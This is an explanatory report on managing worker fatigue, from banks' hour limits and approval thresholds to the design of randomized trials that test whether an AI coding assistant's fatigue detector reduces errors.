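Investment banks have dealt with fatigue mostly by counting hours. In September 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that JPMorgan Chase was limiting junior bankers to 80 hours a week in most cases, with exceptions for live deals. Bank of America was introducing a tool for junior staff to record their time in more detail. American medical residents have the same 80-hour weekly limit, which averages more than 13 hours a day over a six-day week.

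A limit based on self-reported hours is easy to evade. A month earlier, the same newspaper had reported that some managers at Bank of America told junior staff to understate their hours. Records of computer activity would be harder to falsify, and a bank could compare them with the timesheets.

Such records can also understate how long people work. A junior banker who finishes a presentation at nine in the evening may wait until one in the morning for a senior colleague's comments. The computer records almost no activity in those four hours, but the banker loses as much sleep as if they had been typing. To enforce a weekly limit, the bank should therefore count the hours people have to be available, which it can do without keystroke records or a fatigue score.

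### Controls that apply to everyone

Banks already have controls that protect against tired people's mistakes without detecting who is tired. A trade limit blocks any order above a set size. Under the four-eyes principle, a second employee has to approve a large payment. Cooling-off periods let customers change their minds. In the European Union, people generally have 14 days to withdraw from a consumer credit agreement.

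Citigroup's experience in May 2022 shows why these controls shouldn't depend on fatigue. A trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's systems blocked part of it but sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader canceled the rest. British regulators, who fined the firm in 2024, found that the trader could dismiss a pop-up of warnings without scrolling down to read them all. The error happened in the morning, when a fatigue detector would probably not have flagged the trader, but a firm limit on order size would have stopped it at any hour.

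A detector might still help a bank decide which payments need a second approval. Let *q* be the chance that a payment is wrong and the first employee misses it, *h* the share of the payment that a second approval would then save on average, and *K* the cost of the second person's time. The approval is worth its cost when the size of the payment exceeds

*K* / (*q*·*h*)

Suppose a second approval costs $20 and saves 40% of a wrong payment on average, and an alert employee lets through one wrong payment in 10,000. For alert employees, the second approval is then worth its cost on payments above $500,000. If tiredness doubles the error rate and employees are tired 10% of the time, a bank with no fatigue detector should require a second approval for all payments above about $455,000.

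With the stronger detector from the earlier examples, the bank could use two thresholds. Employees whom the detector flags have a 34% chance of being tired, so their threshold would be about $370,000, compared with about $470,000 for everyone else. The detector would affect only payments between those amounts. Most banks would find it simpler to set one threshold at $370,000 and pay for a few more approvals.

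If tiredness multiplied the error rate by ten, the two thresholds would be about $124,000 and $320,000, and the detector would begin to look worthwhile. Its value depends on how much more often employees make serious errors when they're tired. Neither the forecasts nor the loan decisions show this, because the analysts made forecasting errors, not payment errors, and the loan study inferred mistakes from approval rates.

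### Undoing a mistake and finding a replacement

A bank can often reverse a mistake for a price. It can buy back shares that a trader sold by accident, or ask the receiving bank to return a payment, though a fraudster may have emptied the account by then. A hospital can cancel a drug order until a nurse gives the dose, but after that it can only treat the effects. A hospital therefore has to check for mistakes before the drug reaches the patient, while a bank can also review the day's transactions in the evening.

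Fatigue checks on hospital staff and on employees who handle clients' money are not paternalistic, because they protect patients and clients. Someone trading their own savings at midnight mainly risks their own money, so an assistant that blocked those trades would be paternalistic unless the person had set the limit in advance.

The fields differ most in how easily someone else can take over. A trader in New York can often pass an order to a colleague in Singapore, where it is morning, and many loan applications can wait until the next day. A bank can therefore realistically send a tired person home, and it usually needs only a clock to decide when. A live deal or a complicated losing position is harder to hand over, as work on a hospital ward is, because the colleague would first have to learn what the tired trader already knows.

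## Testing whether the feature reduces errors

No one seems to have published a randomized trial that counted users' mistakes when an AI assistant responded to their fatigue. The closest tests of assistants, by Wani and by Gadhvi and colleagues, measured how demanding the work felt. On AdaptAI's web-page coding task, people reported less frustration but no significant change on the rest of the workload questionnaire.

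### The closest trials so far

*An oculometrics-based biofeedback system to impede fatigue development during computer work* (Zargari Marandi, Madeleine and colleagues, 2019) reports the closest trial in ordinary computer work. Twenty young adults memorized and redrew patterns of dots for about half an hour on each of two days. On one day they asked for 25-second exercise breaks when they felt tired, and on the other an eye tracker chose when the breaks came. Half the group started with each version. Participants rated the workload at 55 when the eye tracker timed the breaks and 65 when they timed their own, but neither their performance nor their sleepiness differed significantly.

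The lower workload may have had nothing to do with detecting fatigue. When people chose their own breaks, they had to keep judging how tired they were while memorizing patterns. Breaks at random moments would also have spared them that judging, but the experiment didn't include any.

In a longer study of stress rather than fatigue, *Design of Digital Workplace Stress-Reduction Intervention Systems* (2022), Howe, Morshed and colleagues followed 86 people for four weeks. Some scheduled their own short exercises, while others got a prompt when software judged that they were stressed. The prompted group completed significantly more exercises, but their stress did not fall significantly more. According to *Toward Tailoring Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention Systems for Workplace Stress Reduction* (2024), one of the five parts of the software's stress score was how much of the day had passed.

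Researchers have tested many other prompts on office workers, but mostly to get them to sit less. The review *The effect of computer prompt in breaks of sedentary behaviour* covers 1,164 people, with a median of only 30 per study. The three-arm randomized trial in *Impact of Booster Breaks and Computer Prompts on Physical Activity* (Taylor, Paxton and colleagues, 2016) also focused on activity and sitting.

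### Running the detector silently

A designer should first run the detector for several weeks without letting the assistant act on its scores. Users consent to the test and work as usual while the detector records a score at each check. At random moments, the assistant asks some of them to rate their fatigue and take a short reaction test. Reviewers later identify which approved changes were faulty.

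The designer then compares the scores with the ratings, the reaction times and, most importantly, the errors. If the scores don't predict errors any better than time on task and hours awake do, the assistant can use those two measures instead.

The comparison has to use people whose data did not train the detector. The eye-tracking model had an AUC of 0.89 on its training data but 0.64 when Zargari Marandi and colleagues tested it on each person after training it on the others. In the live sessions, it flagged 59% of the fatigued stretches and 26% of the alert ones. Since people were fatigued in 55 of 180 stretches, only about half of its alarms were correct.

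The silent run also shows how often alarms would occur, which affects how long the main trial will take. The protocol *Evaluating and Optimizing Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions in a Digital Mental Health Intervention* describes a similar plan for a chronic-pain app. A four-week trial will show how often the app's triggers fire and whether people respond, and the researchers will use the results to design a 12-week trial.

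### Comparing the detector with random timing

Comparing errors before and after the launch isn't enough. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested warnings about chatbot risks by having everyone work first without them and then with them. It acknowledges that a change in people's tasks, or their growing awareness of being in a study about risk, could explain any difference. The problem would be worse in code review, because the reviewers Yu and colleagues followed approved more of the agents' work as they gained experience. A fatigue feature launched halfway through would have seemed to make them less careful.

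The software should therefore assign each session at random to one of three arms at the start, and run the detector in all three. In the detector arm, the assistant responds when the score crosses the threshold, for example by asking the developer how many programs still read the column. In the no-response arm, it doesn't respond to the score. In the random-time arm, it gives the same response as often as in the detector arm, but at times that don't depend on the user's score.

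The random-time arm has a precedent. In *A Psychophysiological Assessment of the Efficacy of Event-Related Potentials and Electroencephalogram*, Prinzel (1998) randomly assigned 36 people to three versions of a tracking task that switched between manual and automatic control. In the first group, each person's own brain activity determined the switches. The second group got the same sequences of switches as the first, regardless of their own brain activity, and the third got random sequences. The first group made smaller tracking errors than either of the others. This is good evidence that timing help to a person's state can matter, though scalp electrodes provide far more information about that state than a chat does.

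If most alarms come in the evening and the random responses are spread evenly over the day, the detector may outperform them only because it acts later. Using the alarm times from other people's sessions as the random times prevents this, so any remaining advantage has to come from information specific to this user.

The designer should compare the detector and no-response arms by counting errors after the first alarm in flagged sessions, since the assistant treats both arms alike until then. The comparison with the random-timing arm has to include every session. A random response at four o'clock might prevent an alarm at six, so the flagged sessions in that arm would no longer be comparable to those in the detector arm.

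Randomizing sessions lets each person serve as their own comparison. A related design, the micro-randomized trial, randomizes every decision to intervene. *Designing m-Health interventions for precision mental health support* gives the example of a daily medication reminder, which software could randomize more than 100 times per person in four months. However, effects can carry over. If the assistant stops a developer on Monday, the developer may check more carefully on Tuesday, when the assistant does nothing, and this would hide some of the benefit.

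Assigning each person to one arm for the whole trial avoids most of this. *Effect of restriction of the number of concurrently open records* did so with 3,356 clinicians and counted wrong-patient errors per ordering session. But one person's sessions tend to be alike, so the trial needs more of them, by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)·*ρ*

where *m* is the number of sessions per person and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With 50 sessions each and a correlation of 0.02, the trial has to be about twice as large.

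### What to count

| Outcome | How to measure it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found later | Reviewers who don't know the arm check a random sample of approved changes | Reviewers miss errors too |
| Rework | Logs show changes that someone undid and redid | More rework can mean that people notice more mistakes |
| Harm to others | Reports of outages, lost records or injured patients | Such events may be too rare to compare |
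| Time lost | Time spent on the response and getting back to work | It leaves out later repairs that the response prevented |
| Switching off | Share of each arm that disables the feature | People may leave it on and ignore it |
| Sleep and hours worked | Volunteers' sleep data and the last activity of the day | Work may move to another device |

Software can count rework from logs, as it did in the hospital trial of wrong-patient orders. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) extends that method to orders re-entered for the same patient with one detail changed, such as the dose. Researchers then phone the clinician to ask whether the first order was a mistake. In one year, clinicians at the researchers' health system canceled 385,965 of 21.4 million orders within 30 minutes. A coding assistant could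 similarly look for changes that a developer reverses and resubmits with a different table or column name.

This count misses errors that nobody notices. If the assistant's response makes tired developers more attentive, they may notice more errors, and the count could rise even though fewer bad changes survive. The trial therefore also needs reviewers who don't know which arm a change came from.

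Clicks on "take a break" are a poor substitute for any of these outcomes. A developer can click and then answer email for ten minutes. In the stress study, people were less likely to respond to a prompt when they had more meetings, so the click rate partly measured how busy they were.

Satisfaction scores can also point to the wrong design. Howe and colleagues found that people rated low-effort exercises highest, but more demanding ones reduced stress the most.

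Earlier studies of short breaks found that people can feel better without performing better. In *Take a break* (Partridge, Taib and colleagues, 2023), 45 specialists read 40 sets of breast scans. Those who took a break reported less fatigue (33% compared with 44%), but both groups were right 87% of the time. The breaks weren't randomized, and the scans included only 19 cancers, so a small benefit is still possible. In *Face matching in a long task*, people judged whether two photos showed the same person. As the task went on, they increasingly answered "same", and their accuracy on pairs of different people fell to nearly 50%. Five-minute rests made no detectable difference.

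MacRumors' *OpenAI Adds Break Reminders and Mental Health Features to ChatGPT* (2025) reports that when OpenAI launched its break reminders, it said it measured success by whether people leave after finishing what they came for. That is a sensible measure for overuse, but it can miss errors, because a developer who deletes the wrong column and leaves thinking the work is done would still count as a success.

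### How many sessions a trial needs

Suppose that 4% of flagged sessions contain a serious error and the designer hopes to reduce this to 3%. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real, and a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. The number of sessions needed in each arm is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

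where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Here the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0675 / 0.0001, or about 5,300 sessions per arm.

This assumes the response helps everyone who gets it. If it helps only tired users, false alarms reduce the average effect. With the weaker detector from the earlier examples, 16.5% of flagged users are tired, so the average fall is 0.165 percentage points. The last column assumes one response per session in both arms and that 10% of random responses reach a tired user.

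| Who benefits | Average fall (points) | Sessions per arm, against no response | Sessions per arm, against random timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone flagged | 1 | 5,300 | No difference to find |
| Tired users, stronger detector | 0.34 | 50,000 | 99,000 |
| Tired users, weaker detector | 0.165 | 217,000 | 1.4 million |

If 1,000 developers each had one flagged session per working day, filling two arms of 217,000 sessions each would take about 20 months. Adelman and colleagues analyzed more than 900,000 ordering sessions in their hospital trial, so trials of this size are possible, but only if software can count the outcome.

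The table also assumes that tired and alert users start with the same error rate. Suppose instead that tired developers make serious errors in 10% of sessions and alert ones in 4%, and that the assistant's response lowers the tired developers' rate to 4%. A trial of the weaker detector then needs only about 6,900 sessions per arm. But the response would have to work as well as a night's sleep did in the earlier database example.

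Designers only need to look for effects large enough to be worthwhile. If the response takes 3 minutes and a serious error wastes eight hours, the response has to prevent one serious error in every 160 flagged sessions to make up for the time it takes. That is a fall of 0.625 percentage points in the error rate, which a trial can detect with about 14,300 sessions per arm. A fall of 0.165 points would make up for the time only if a serious error wasted about 30 hours.

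Making errors more common would also shrink the trial. With users' consent, the assistant could occasionally propose a faulty change on a copy of the database. If people normally approve 40% of these and the response cuts that to 30% among tired users, a trial of the weaker detector would need about 13,700 planted changes per arm instead of 217,000 sessions. But people who know some changes are planted may check more carefully than usual.

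A study that is too small can also hold back a useful idea. According to *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, safety researchers suggested nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. Some at OpenAI thought the supporting study was too small and poorly designed, and the idea was dropped. It was revived months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

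### How such trials go wrong

People may type differently when they know software is timing them. Giving every arm the same notice keeps the comparison fair, but the detector may behave differently once users forget they are being timed. The designer can check for this by comparing the first and last weeks of the silent run.

If two engineers share an on-call account, the baseline mixes data from both, and a shift change can look like sudden fatigue. The designer should exclude shared accounts before seeing any results.

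Some errors take months to surface. Every session therefore needs the same follow-up period, perhaps 90 days, or the earliest sessions will seem to have the most errors. If only half of the serious errors surface in that time, the trial will be comparing error rates of 2% and 1.5%, and will need about 10,800 sessions instead of 5,300.

Checking the results ten times at equal intervals, and stopping at the first one that passes the 5% test, raises the chance of a false finding from 5% to about 19%. The team should fix the number of checks, the main outcome and the analysis beforehand. Andersson and colleagues also specified in advance which results would count as support for decision fatigue, which as lack of support and which as inconclusive.

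The analysis should include people who switch the feature off. They are probably the ones it annoyed most, so leaving them out would make the feature look better than it is. A low dropout rate also doesn't show that people like a feature. In *Using an e-Health Intervention to Reduce Prolonged Sitting in UK Office Workers*, few people left the trial, but some participants complained in interviews about lost autonomy and interrupted work.

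### When to withdraw the feature

The team should agree on conditions for withdrawal before the trial starts, when no one has a launch to defend.

- If the detector arm does no better than the random-time arm in a trial large enough to show a worthwhile difference, the team should remove the detector. It can keep the response on a timer if random timing beat no response.
- If the whole confidence interval for the fall in errors lies below the smallest worthwhile fall, the response should go too.
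- If serious errors or harm to others appear to rise, the team should pause the feature on weaker evidence than it would require to declare a success. Someone outside the product team should watch these figures.
- If one group of users, such as people with a motor condition, gets far more false alarms and a personal baseline doesn't fix this, the team should turn detection off for that group.
- If people start working later or sleeping less, they may be treating the absence of an alarm as permission to continue, and the team should withdraw the detector.
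- If an employer uses the scores to judge staff, the team should cut off access to them, even if the feature reduces errors.

The team should also repeat the silent run after any major change to the assistant. A detector trained on how quickly people approve commands, for example, would have lost most of its data when Claude Code stopped asking for most approvals.
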